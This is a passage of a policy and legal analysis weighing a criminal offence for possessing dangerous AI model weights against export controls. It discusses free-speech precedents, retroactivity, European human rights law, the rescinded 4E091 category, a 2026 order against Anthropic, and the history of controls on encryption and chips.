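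A ban on a particular fine-tune made for crime might work for only a few days, since its maker can train another from a legal base model. Police would probably achieve more by going after the sellers and the forums that carry their ads, as they did with booters (DDoS-for-hire services).

### Does restriction make the risk harder to see?

Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open weights may undermine safety. Gomes reasons that people who lose legal access will still want AI and, without "governed alternatives" such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services, will turn to informal channels and foreign providers. Authorities would then see less of what people are doing. Gomes would rather build controls into AI chips, so that the weights could circulate widely while the hardware recorded or limited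 certain uses.

The argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect, because none of it compares behaviour before and after a restriction on weights. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips despite export controls. This shows that some buyers evade controls, but not how many others gave up. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools, but breaking a workplace rule is very different from risking prison for possessing a file. The paper also points to the more than two million models on Hugging Face, but they accumulated without a possession ban.

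Gomes's argument also depends on there being much oversight to lose. A ban might deprive the authorities of some useful information, such as download records and public discussion of what a model can do, but a person who runs a legal open-weight model at home is already almost invisible to them.

The closure of the hacking forum's booter section offers a better test. Vu and colleagues describe customers and sellers scattering to separate channels on Discord and Telegram, the kind of movement Gomes predicts. This made activity harder to monitor, but attacks fell by 30% for 13 weeks.

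Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, particularly from extreme abilities, claiming only that displacement may cancel out the benefit. The chip controls would also take years to have much effect, because existing chips would remain in use.

Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* warns that stopping American companies from publishing weights would push the world towards Chinese models. People have already built more than 200,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. The warning is a good objection to a ban on American releases, but it applies less to a possession offence that covers any sufficiently dangerous model, wherever it comes from. Users in other countries could still choose Chinese models.

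A ban can be worthwhile even if most people get round it, and this is the best reply to both objections. Suppose 100 people want to attack companies with a stolen model, but because of the ban, 70 switch at once to an equally good substitute and 30 wait six months for a free model to catch up. The ban has then prevented 180 of a possible 600 person-months of attacks. If software companies use those six months to fix the flaws that the model can find, the 30 who waited will also do less damage when they start.

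Delay is less valuable against biological weapons, because society can't immunize people as quickly as a company can patch a browser. Six months might be enough to tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA, but probably not to develop and distribute vaccines against an unknown disease.

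## Would free speech and fair notice rules allow such an offence?

Free speech and fair notice rules would probably allow such an offence if the law identifies the banned models clearly, applies only from a future date and gives holders time to delete their copies. The greatest uncertainty is in the United States, where no court seems to have decided whether model weights are speech. If weights are speech, a ban on published weights would be hard to defend, but bans on stolen weights and models fine-tuned for crime would probably survive.

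### Is a weights file speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. Lawyers who think it covers model weights usually start with the encryption cases of the 1990s, when Americans needed a licence to export strong encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department refused him permission to share the program and a paper describing it. He sued and won. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed that his source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was speech. The court reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The trial judge had also considered object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, to be speech, but the appeals court declined to go that far. It later withdrew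 its opinion to rehear the case, and the dispute ended before the rehearing, so the opinion is not binding.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. In his case, the Sixth Circuit ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges must consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. In 2001 the Second Circuit also accepted that the code for DeCSS, a program that unlocks DVDs, was speech, but it upheld an order against posting it because the order was aimed at what the program did.

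Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights are less like speech than any of these programs, because even a skilled engineer can't learn an idea by reading billions of numbers. He cites the law professor Orin Kerr's point that handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make padlocks speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the litigation risks facing AI laws, likewise concludes that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not weights.

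In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) argues that a language model is pure speech because it encodes a huge body of human writing, which the developer selects much as an editor compiles an anthology. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts, for example, would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. People can't read a model's raw weights, but they can't read the raw data of a digital photograph either, and the First Amendment protects photographs.

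That is a good answer to the point about readability, but decoding a photograph always gives the same picture, whereas a language model can produce text that neither its developer nor its user had thought of. Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein therefore argue, in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, that models are tools for expression, which get weaker protection than expression itself. Salib compares this with the rules on loudspeakers. Their view seems better for a general model, especially under a law aimed at hacking, because the ability to write exploits is not an opinion. Paradis's argument is stronger for a model that someone has trained to promote an opinion.

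Under the latest appeals court ruling on code, First Amendment protection depends partly on how people use the code. Defense Distributed, the group behind the Liberator pistol, challenged New Jersey's ban on distributing gun blueprints to unlicensed people. In February 2026, the Third Circuit held in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that the First Amendment covers some code, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". The group lost because it had not given enough detail to show which kind of code its files were. Under this approach, weights might count as speech when a scientist shares them so that colleagues can study how the model works, but not when a security firm runs them to find software flaws.

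Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. New Jersey initially chose not to respond, but the Court requested a response and the state filed one on 25 November, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). At the start of December the Court had not announced its decision on whether to hear the case.

Even if weights are only tools, a ban might restrict the speech of people who write with them. Judges have not settled whether a model's output is speech. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) criticises one of the first judges to consider the question, who wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that a person uses a model to produce. But Rozenshtein points out that most people use models through online services and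 don't need the weights. A ban on one model would leave them many other ways to write.

### How good would the government's reasons have to be?

If weights have nothing to do with speech, a court would uphold a ban that had any rational basis, and almost any safety law has one. If weights are tools for speech, or mix expression with function, the court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. The government would then have to show that the ban serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and does not restrict much more expression than necessary.

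In January 2025 the Supreme Court assumed that this test applied to a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Court unanimously upheld the law, despite TikTok's roughly 170 million American users, because the government feared that China would collect their data. The government would need a different reason to ban weights, since a model can run on someone's own computer without sending data anywhere. Preventing serious cyberattacks would be important enough, but the ban would be most open to challenge for its breadth, particularly if it threatened thousands of harmless holders for every criminal.

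If weights are pure speech, the court would probably apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it. A defendant could argue that the government should punish only people who intend to misuse the model, or that banning it achieves little while an equally capable model remains legal. Few laws pass this test, but Mark and Scher think AI safety rules could. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans from training listed terrorist groups even in resolving disputes peacefully, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States.

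*Holder* would help a government that wanted to stop people from supplying weights to terrorists, but it is a weaker precedent for punishing possession, because a hobbyist who keeps a model at home isn't supporting anyone. The Court emphasised that the law covered only support given to terrorist groups or coordinated with them, and left people free to speak independently.

Stolen weights and criminal fine-tunes are easier cases. Laws against receiving stolen property apply regardless of the property's content, and the First Amendment doesn't protect speech integral to a crime. A journalist investigating a theft might have a better claim than other holders, because in 2001 the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded phone call but had played no part in the recording. But journalists can usually report on stolen weights without keeping a working copy.

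The government's motive matters too. Congress could try to ban a Chinese model because it writes exploits, but courts would almost certainly reject a ban on models for repeating the Chinese Communist Party's opinions. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it.

A licensing system would also raise a problem, because courts distrust rules that make people ask officials for permission to speak. Mark and Scher list the safeguards that courts have required: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify any refusal. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. That is sensible,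 because a security researcher needs a quick answer and a right of appeal whether or not her model counts as speech.

### Having the file at home

American law sometimes lets people possess at home what they may not sell. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court accepted that Georgia could regulate obscenity, but held that it could not punish a man merely for having obscene films at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court refused to extend this protection to photographs of child sexual abuse. It said Ohio was trying to protect the children and destroy the market for the pictures, whereas Georgia had been trying to control what people thought.

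AI-generated images fall between the two. Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, allegedly ran the image model Stable Diffusion on his laptop with add-on software that let it depict genitals. Prosecutors say he made hundreds of realistic images of children who did not exist and sent some to a real child on Instagram. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and with transferring them to a minor. A district judge dismissed only the possession charge.

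The Seventh Circuit upheld that dismissal on 25 August 2026 in *United States v. Steven Anderegg*. The government argued that offenders could use such images to groom children and that the images might make abuse seem normal. It also argued that banning them would shrink the market for real abuse images, and that investigators could no longer tell generated images from real ones. The court replied that the Supreme Court had rejected all of these arguments in 2002 in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, a case about computer-generated images. Two of the three judges added that the Supreme Court should give new guidance, noting that developers had trained some image models on real abuse images, so demand for generated images might create demand for real ones. The other charges against Anderegg remain.

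The ruling binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and it doesn't protect the model Anderegg used. Prosecutors did not charge him with possessing the model. A state with a law like Tennessee's could therefore argue that possessing an image generator at home is a crime even if possessing its obscene output is not. A defendant would reply that the state was using a ban on the tool to get around *Stanley*.

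Dangerous weights fit neither *Stanley* nor *Osborne* well. The holder's best argument comes from *Stanley*, where the Court compared banning obscene films because they might lead to crime with banning chemistry books because someone might use them to distil illegal spirits. In *Free Speech Coalition*, the Court said that the government can't ban speech because it makes a crime more likely at some indefinite time. A government would want to ban published weights for the same reason, so the offence would be hard to defend if a court treated the weights as speech. *Osborne* would do little to help the government, because making a hacking model does not normally involve abusing anyone.

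The government would have a good reply, because the Court said in a footnote to *Stanley* that the decision did not affect laws against possessing drugs, guns or stolen goods. In the same footnote, it left open whether compelling reasons could justify punishing people for having recorded material that might endanger national security. A capable model is more like equipment than a chemistry book, because it can carry out much of the work that a book leaves to the reader. The footnote applies most clearly to stolen weights, since they are also stolen goods in the ordinary sense.

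*Stanley* would be of limited use because it protects the privacy of the home. It wouldn't help a company, and it probably wouldn't help someone who keeps a large model on a rented server. A person with a small model on a laptop at home would have the best claim.

### Would people know what was banned?

A criminal law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it gives police and prosecutors no real standard to follow. A law banning models named on a public list would easily pass this test, but a ban on "models that pose a serious risk to public safety" might not. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and then guess how much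 risk was too much. Someone judging a model's risk would similarly have to imagine its typical user.

Courts accept definitions even when some cases are hard to classify. In 1982 the Supreme Court upheld a local law requiring a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. In the New Jersey case, the district court found that the law gave fair notice of which gun files it covered, and the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of the challenge. A ban on models made or adapted for fraud would probably be clear enough too, especially if prosecutors had to prove that the holder knew the model's purpose.

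A clause covering all derivatives of a listed model is precise in principle. A knowledge requirement would protect most holders who can't tell where a file came from. Congress could also let an agency update the list, within limits. In 1991, the Supreme Court upheld the system for temporarily banning new drugs, partly because Congress had told officials what to consider. But Mark and Scher warn that no existing agency has clear authority to restrict models, so Congress would have to pass a new law.

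### People who had the model before the ban

Suppose a programmer legally downloads an open-weight model in January. In June Congress bans possession of it from 1 October, and she still has the file on 2 October. The Constitution forbids retroactive punishment, so a court couldn't convict her for downloading the model or for keeping it through September. It could convict her for keeping it in October, because that is new conduct after the ban took effect. The Supreme Court reached this result in *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), about a Georgia man who had legally bought alcohol for his own use before the state banned possessing it.

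She would still need a fair chance to comply. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a woman who had not registered with the Los Angeles police as a felon, because there was no evidence that she knew or was likely to know of the duty. Later courts have applied that ruling narrowly, but keeping a forgotten file is passive in the same way as failing to register. An email to registered downloaders and a grace period would make a prosecution much fairer. Companies might need longer than hobbyists, as DoorDash's estimate of up to six months for one system suggests.

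The US ban on bump stocks shows what can go wrong. A bump stock uses a rifle's recoil to let it fire almost as fast as a machine gun. The federal firearms agency, the ATF, had repeatedly told makers that these devices were legal. After a gunman used them to kill dozens of people in Las Vegas in 2017, the agency reversed its position, announcing in December 2018 that they met the existing legal definition of a machine gun. Owners had until late March 2019 to destroy their bump stocks or hand them in, without compensation. The ATF estimated that Americans owned between 280,000 and 520,000 of them.

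The ATF promised not to treat possession before the deadline as a crime. That was fair to owners but hard to reconcile with its reasoning that bump stocks had always been machine guns, which implied that owners had been breaking the law all along. Michael Cargill, a Texas gun dealer, handed in two bump stocks and sued. By the time the Supreme Court ruled in June 2024, many owners had destroyed bump stocks they had owned legally. The Court held six to three that the agency had misread the law, because a rifle with a bump stock doesn't fire more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger".

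The ruling left Congress free to ban bump stocks by changing the law, as Justice Alito wrote in a separate opinion. A government that wanted to ban weights should therefore pass a new statute instead of relying on a broad reading of an old one. Suppose it decided that a hacking model already counts as an illegal hacking device, and a court later rejected that interpretation. People who had deleted the model could download it again, but a company couldn't easily recover a fine-tune it had deleted.

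Bump-stock owners also sued for compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. They lost in *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), where the Federal Circuit reasoned that federal law already banned machine guns when they bought the devices, so their ownership had always been subject to a valid interpretation of that ban. *Cargill* later undermined this reasoning, which in any case would not apply to weights that no earlier law restricted. Other precedents still favour the government. In *Samuels*, for example, the Supreme Court let Georgia destroy the alcohol without paying for it.

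Compensation would matter little to most holders, who downloaded the model for free and could run another on the same computers. But a company that had spent $500,000 fine-tuning a model would have a real loss. Congress could compensate such companies even if the Constitution did not require it, perhaps only if they proved what they had spent and that they had deleted the files. This would also give companies a reason to report their copies. People who stole a model or fine-tuned one for criminal use would have no good claim to compensation.

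### The European position

The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain and all EU members, raises similar questions. Article 7 forbids punishing people for conduct that was not a crime at the time, and requires the law to be clear enough for people to foresee the consequences of their actions, though not with complete certainty. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), the manager of a supermarket that sold products such as vitamin C complained that the French definition of a medicine was too vague. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed, saying that professionals can be expected to take legal advice. A software company could expect the same answer, but a hobbyist would have a stronger case.

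Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information. The European Court of Human Rights has applied it to the means of receiving information as well as the content, for example to a satellite dish in a 1990 Swiss case. A European judge might therefore spend less time than an American one on whether weights are speech, and more on whether the ban is proportionate. The government would have to show that the law pursues a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime, and restricts this freedom no more than that aim justifies.

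Proportionality depends on the punishment as well as the ban. In 2011 the court rejected a complaint from Ulla Karttunen, a Finnish artist convicted of possessing and distributing child abuse images that she had downloaded for an exhibition criticising how easy they were to find. The Finnish courts had imposed no penalty, which helped to make the interference with her free expression proportionate. A five-year sentence for a researcher who kept a banned model to study its safety would be much harder to justify than a fine for a company that ignored repeated warnings.

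The Convention also protects property, though it gives governments wide discretion to control dangerous things. Britain paid owners for the guns they surrendered when it banned most handguns in 1997, and the European Court of Human Rights later rejected a gun dealer's claim for lost business. If a British court found a ban on weights disproportionate, it could interpret the law more narrowly or declare it incompatible with the Convention, but it couldn't strike down an Act of Parliament.

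## How does a possession offence compare with export controls?

Export controls are better at keeping closed weights inside the companies that trained them, while a possession offence is better at reaching people within the country who already have a stolen copy. Neither does much about weights that anyone can download. The main practical advantage of export controls is that the government mostly has to supervise a few large companies rather than everyone who could store a copy. But the United States never enforced its one export category for model weights, and repealed it in November 2026.

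### How American export controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of goods, software and technology that have civilian uses but could also help a foreign military. It publishes a list of controlled items. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the planned use, so a chip that needs no licence for Canada may need one for China. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that generally can't receive American technology without a licence.

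Under US export controls, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person counts as exporting it to that person's country, even if the release happens inside the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Permanent residents don't count as foreign, but an engineer on a work visa does. If BIS controlled a company's weights, the company might need a licence before letting that engineer open the file. The rules also apply to an item after it leaves the United States, so a firm in Singapore may need American permission to send a controlled chip on to China.

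BIS can fine a company for an unlicensed export without proving that the company knew it was doing wrong. The maximum fine for each violation is the larger of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over sales to the Chinese company Huawei, although it said it had believed the sales were legal. Only wilful violations can lead to prison. The maximum sentence is 20 years, which the Hawley bill copied. An honest mistake can therefore lead to a fine but not to prison, whereas under a strict-liability possession offence the hobbyist who downloaded "Storyteller" could be convicted of a crime.

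BIS does not control software or technology that somebody has published, for instance by posting it on a website for anyone to download. Open-weight models are therefore mostly outside export controls, however dangerous they are. A thief who posts stolen weights online might weaken the controls on them, because people who download them later could argue that they are now published.

Export law also contains something close to a possession offence. It forbids people to store or use a controlled item if they know it was exported illegally. This could cover a data-centre company in Dubai that knowingly keeps smuggled American weights, if sending them there required a licence. It wouldn't cover an American who buys stolen weights from another American and keeps them in the United States, because nobody has exported anything.

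### The category for closed weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created export-control category 4E091 in the last week of the Biden administration. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country, even an ally. BIS argued that storing models abroad increased the risk of theft, and it planned to judge applications partly by the security measures the recipient had agreed to. It chose to control weights because a model's design and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to work out, whereas training new weights is much harder.

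Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the export control category covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS exempted open-weight models because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks at the time. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, since a foreign buyer could download the open one instead. The second exemption was clever because the control on an ageing model would have lapsed automatically once an open model surpassed it, whereas a ban on possessing a named model would continue until it was repealed.

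Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which Gomes describes as "effectively dead on arrival". The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded it, acknowledging that it "has never been enforced". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the repeal removed 4E091 and took effect on 19 November. Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) gives the repeal's official citation as 91 FR 74970.

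There is therefore no record of how well the category would have worked. Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fell below the threshold, so the category would probably have become outdated.

### The order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic requiring a licence before any foreign person received two of its most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The requirement applied inside the United States too, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. *Statement on the US government directive* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's announcement that the letter came without details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials were worried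 about ways of getting past the models' safeguards, but considered the flaws minor and common to other models.

The department had used a private notice called an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence. Officials regularly send such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented. The government withdrew the order on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was difficult to sustain while comparable abilities remained available elsewhere. A ban on possessing a single model would face the same difficulty.

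Lawyers disagree about whether giving someone access to a model that stays on the developer's servers is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably isn't, because customers send questions and receive answers but never see the weights, design or code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The letter also covered foreign nationals from every country, although the provision it relied on concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China.

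The government's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory can distil any model it has access to, which may be nearly as good as having the weights. But BIS does not count giving a program's object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Harvard Law Review reasons that access to a model likewise shouldn't count as a release just because someone could laboriously copy the model.

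Rozenshtein, who found the government's legal authority plausible but the facts unclear, has suggested that a model's individual answers might count as controlled technology. If so, an explanation of how to make a missile part might need a licence. An article in Just Security argues that existing law clearly covers such output, whether a person or a model produced it. That may be right about missile parts, but it can't justify this order, because the order restricted the whole model and most of the model's answers have nothing to do with weapons.

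The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) considers it novel both to control a model as an item and to treat access to one as an export. Cremean (2026) argues that judges usually defer to the government on exports, so a court might still have accepted the order. A company sued over it on 23 June, but the government withdrew it a week later, apparently before any court had ruled.

The dispute matters less for weights, because someone who has the file has the working technology. Giving a foreign engineer the weights probably counts as a release, even under the Harvard Law Review's reading.

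Despite its legal problems, the order took effect within hours because it was addressed to one company. By contrast, the House committees needed seven months to trace Chinese models in three companies. The order also cut off every American customer, though the government had not meant to restrict any of them. A possession offence would not have affected those customers, since they never held the weights.

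### China's draft restrictions

The best open-weight models are Chinese, and American law can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model in China, but China's government could. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that by July 2026 it was apparently considering export limits on AI technology, including open-weight models. That month President Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing, but also for "security and controllability". In August, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance these goals. In October the Chinese government issued draft restrictions on exporting frontier weights.

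In 2020 China added certain recommendation algorithms to its list of export-controlled technologies, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. A similar rule for weights could stop a Chinese developer before it publishes them, which no British or American possession offence can do. Officials would also have only a handful of leading developers to watch.

The effect of the export controls will depend largely on whether the final rule treats posting weights on a public website as exporting them. As of late November, Zhipu still planned to publish GLM-5.4 despite the draft. Beijing may care more about keeping valuable technology from foreign competitors than about keeping hacking tools from criminals. If so, it might hold back the models that are worth the most money and let out smaller but dangerous ones. Beijing also couldn't do anything about the copies of GLM-5.3 and Kimi that people abroad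 already have.

### Where export controls can still work

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) acknowledges that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Khawam, a former State Department lawyer now at the Law Reform Institute, argues that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only "at the right chokepoints".

A chokepoint is a step that many people depend on but only a few control. Downloading is a poor chokepoint because anyone with a copy can supply the next person. The better chokepoints come before a model's weights are published. Developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train a frontier model, and few companies make those chips. Developers who rely on distillation also need access to somebody else's closed model.

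On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot had built its K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. According to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), he also alleged that Moonshot had relied on export-controlled Nvidia servers accessed through Thailand. If that is true, enforcing the existing chip rules and closing the accounts used for distillation might have made K3 worse or at least delayed it. But neither step could affect people who downloaded the weights after Moonshot published them.

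The November 2026 rule is meant to close the route through foreign data centres. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre that will sell a significant amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are for an American company. "Knowledge" in export law includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an exporter can't safely ignore obvious warning signs.

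The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units on BIS's scale of chip performance. An H100 chip scores a little under 16,000, so the rule applies from about 760 chips. That threshold makes sense for limiting training, but running a compressed one-trillion-parameter model takes only about seven H100s. The rule could therefore delay the development of new dangerous open models and still do almost nothing to stop a gang from using one that has already been released.

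Anthropic argues for both chip controls and action against distillation, partly because they hinder developers American law can't otherwise reach. It also estimates that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. Anthropic would benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, but the reasoning doesn't require trusting Anthropic, since training frontier models plainly takes a great deal of computing power.

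The results of chip export controls so far are disputed. An article in Lawfare calls the controls a cautionary tale because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening. It adds that on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) concludes that controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting American lead.

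The controls may have had an effect even though the gap narrowed, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would have been with unlimited chips. The OpenRouter figure reflects price more than ability, and it leaves out people who use a closed model directly from its developer. Wessner's conclusion seems about right, and the delay from chip controls would make a possession offence more useful. By the formula for the useful life of a ban on stolen weights, if chip controls stretched the gap between open and closed models from six months to nine, a ban on weights stolen on release day would matter for eight and a half months instead of five and a half.

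### What happened with encryption

The United States tried to control software exports in the 1990s, when it treated strong encryption as a weapon of war. The controls were already failing in practice before the better-known free-speech cases.

Companies could generally export encryption only if its keys were short. The web browser Netscape therefore came in two versions, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for foreigners. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke one in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. In early 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, broke another in three and a half hours.

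People abroad could still get strong encryption. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread overseas through the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years over the export, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. Later the program's makers printed its source code in books, which the rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages to rebuild it. Foreign companies also made their own encryption products. A 1999 survey by researchers at George Washington University counted 805 such products from 35 countries outside the US. The US government lifted most of the controls in 2000.

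Export controls on encryption weakened security for lawful users, including some in the United States. A National Research Council committee found in 1996 that many American companies had weakened the encryption in their domestic products because they didn't want to maintain two versions. The weak export-grade option also remained in web software long after anyone needed it. In 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could make many browsers use it, and that more than a third of the secure websites they scanned were vulnerable.

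The controls probably delayed the everyday use of strong encryption abroad, since most people use whatever their software provides. But anyone who cared enough could get it, and those were the people the government most wanted to stop. The same is probably true of published weights, which people can copy as easily as PGP and replace with a foreign alternative.

The history of encryption export controls is poor evidence against controls on closed weights. The mathematics behind PGP was public, so a competent programmer could write a similar program in months. Rebuilding a frontier model from a description of it would take an enormous amount of computing, and its developer has strong commercial reasons to guard the weights.

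### What happened with chips

Smugglers have moved AI chips in bulk, even though chips should be much easier to control than software. Chips are physical objects, few companies make them, and one H100 costs tens of thousands of dollars. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally the previous year, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because outsiders have little information about the trade.

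In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of an IT company over an alleged scheme to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China through an intermediary in Southeast Asia. That is far larger than the case Gomes cites, which involved a network behind $160 million worth of chips. Large prosecutions can mean that enforcement is working or that there is a lot of smuggling to find, and both may be true here. They do show that prosecutors can build such cases, because a shipment that size leaves invoices, customs forms and bank transfers.

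A control on chips can still achieve something when some get through, since a buyer who gets a tenth of the chips can do only about a tenth of the computing. With weights, one successful attempt delivers the whole model, and the recipient can then make as many copies as they like. If the authorities stop 90% of attempts to take something out of the country, a smuggler who sends ten shipments of 1,000 chips will get about 1,000 through on average. A spy who tries ten times to send out a weights file has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

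Export controls on weights therefore have to work almost perfectly, so most of the benefit must come from good security at the developer, which a licence condition could require. The threat of punishment after an export may somewhat deter companies and their staff, but it would do little to deter an intelligence officer.

### The two tools side by side

The table compares current American export law with a possession offence that requires the holder to know what the file is.

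| | Possession offence | Export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Everyone in the country who has a copy | Mainly those who send or release controlled items |
| When liability begins | On knowingly getting or keeping the file | On exporting it or releasing it to a foreign person without a licence |
| Proof needed | Control of the file and knowledge of what it is | For a fine, only the unlicensed export; for prison, wilfulness |
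| Reach over holders at home | Full | None, unless they pass the file to a foreign person |
| Reach abroad | Usually little | Follows the item, but often needs foreign help |
| Effect after publication | Continues, though police will miss most holders | Mostly ends |
| Parties to police | Possibly hundreds of thousands | A few developers for weights; many more resellers and data centres for chips |
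| Cost to lawful users | They lose the model and may face prosecution | Delays, paperwork, and exclusion of foreign staff and customers |

Export controls have fewer parties to police than a possession offence would, but this advantage is smaller for chips than for closed weights. Nvidia's chips pass through server makers, distributors and data centres in dozens of countries, and the recent smuggling cases involve those intermediaries. The developer of a closed model normally has no reason to let anyone else hold the weights, except a cloud company that runs the model on its behalf.

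The two policies also burden different people. A possession offence mainly threatens individuals and small firms, who may have to give up a useful model or hire a lawyer. Export controls mainly affect large companies, which have compliance departments, and foreigners, who can't vote. Export controls are probably easier to introduce for that reason, though the June order shows that they can hurt domestic users too. AI laboratories employ many foreign engineers, so a strict rule on deemed exports could keep some of the people who build and secure a model from working on it.

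### How the two tools fare against each target

An export licensing system can make a developer protect any copy of its closed weights that it keeps abroad or shows to foreign staff. A possession offence does nothing to improve security, but if the weights are stolen, it can be used against a broker in Chicago who sells the file to another American. Export law can't be used against that broker until somebody tries to send the file to a foreigner.

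If the stolen weights go abroad, export law offers the stronger penalty. A foreign cloud company that ran the model could be put on the Entity List and lose its supply of American chips, which might deter it more than a criminal charge in a country its directors never visit. An intelligence agency would care much less. BIS would first have to require a licence for the weights, now that 4E091 is gone. It could put them back on the control list or write to the handful of American companies that have frontier models, and the Anthropic episode suggests that such letters can take effect the same day.

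Export controls mostly can't reach published weights, because the law excludes published information and copies have already spread widely. Another article in Just Security argues that controls on open models would be easy to evade and could reduce American influence abroad. A possession offence could at least make companies and cautious hobbyists delete their copies, though malicious holders would be the least likely to comply. Congress could instead require a licence before anyone publishes a sufficiently dangerous model. That would intervene at a much better time, before copies spread, but it would face the constitutional objections to requiring government permission to speak, and it wouldn't bind the Chinese developers who currently publish the best open models.

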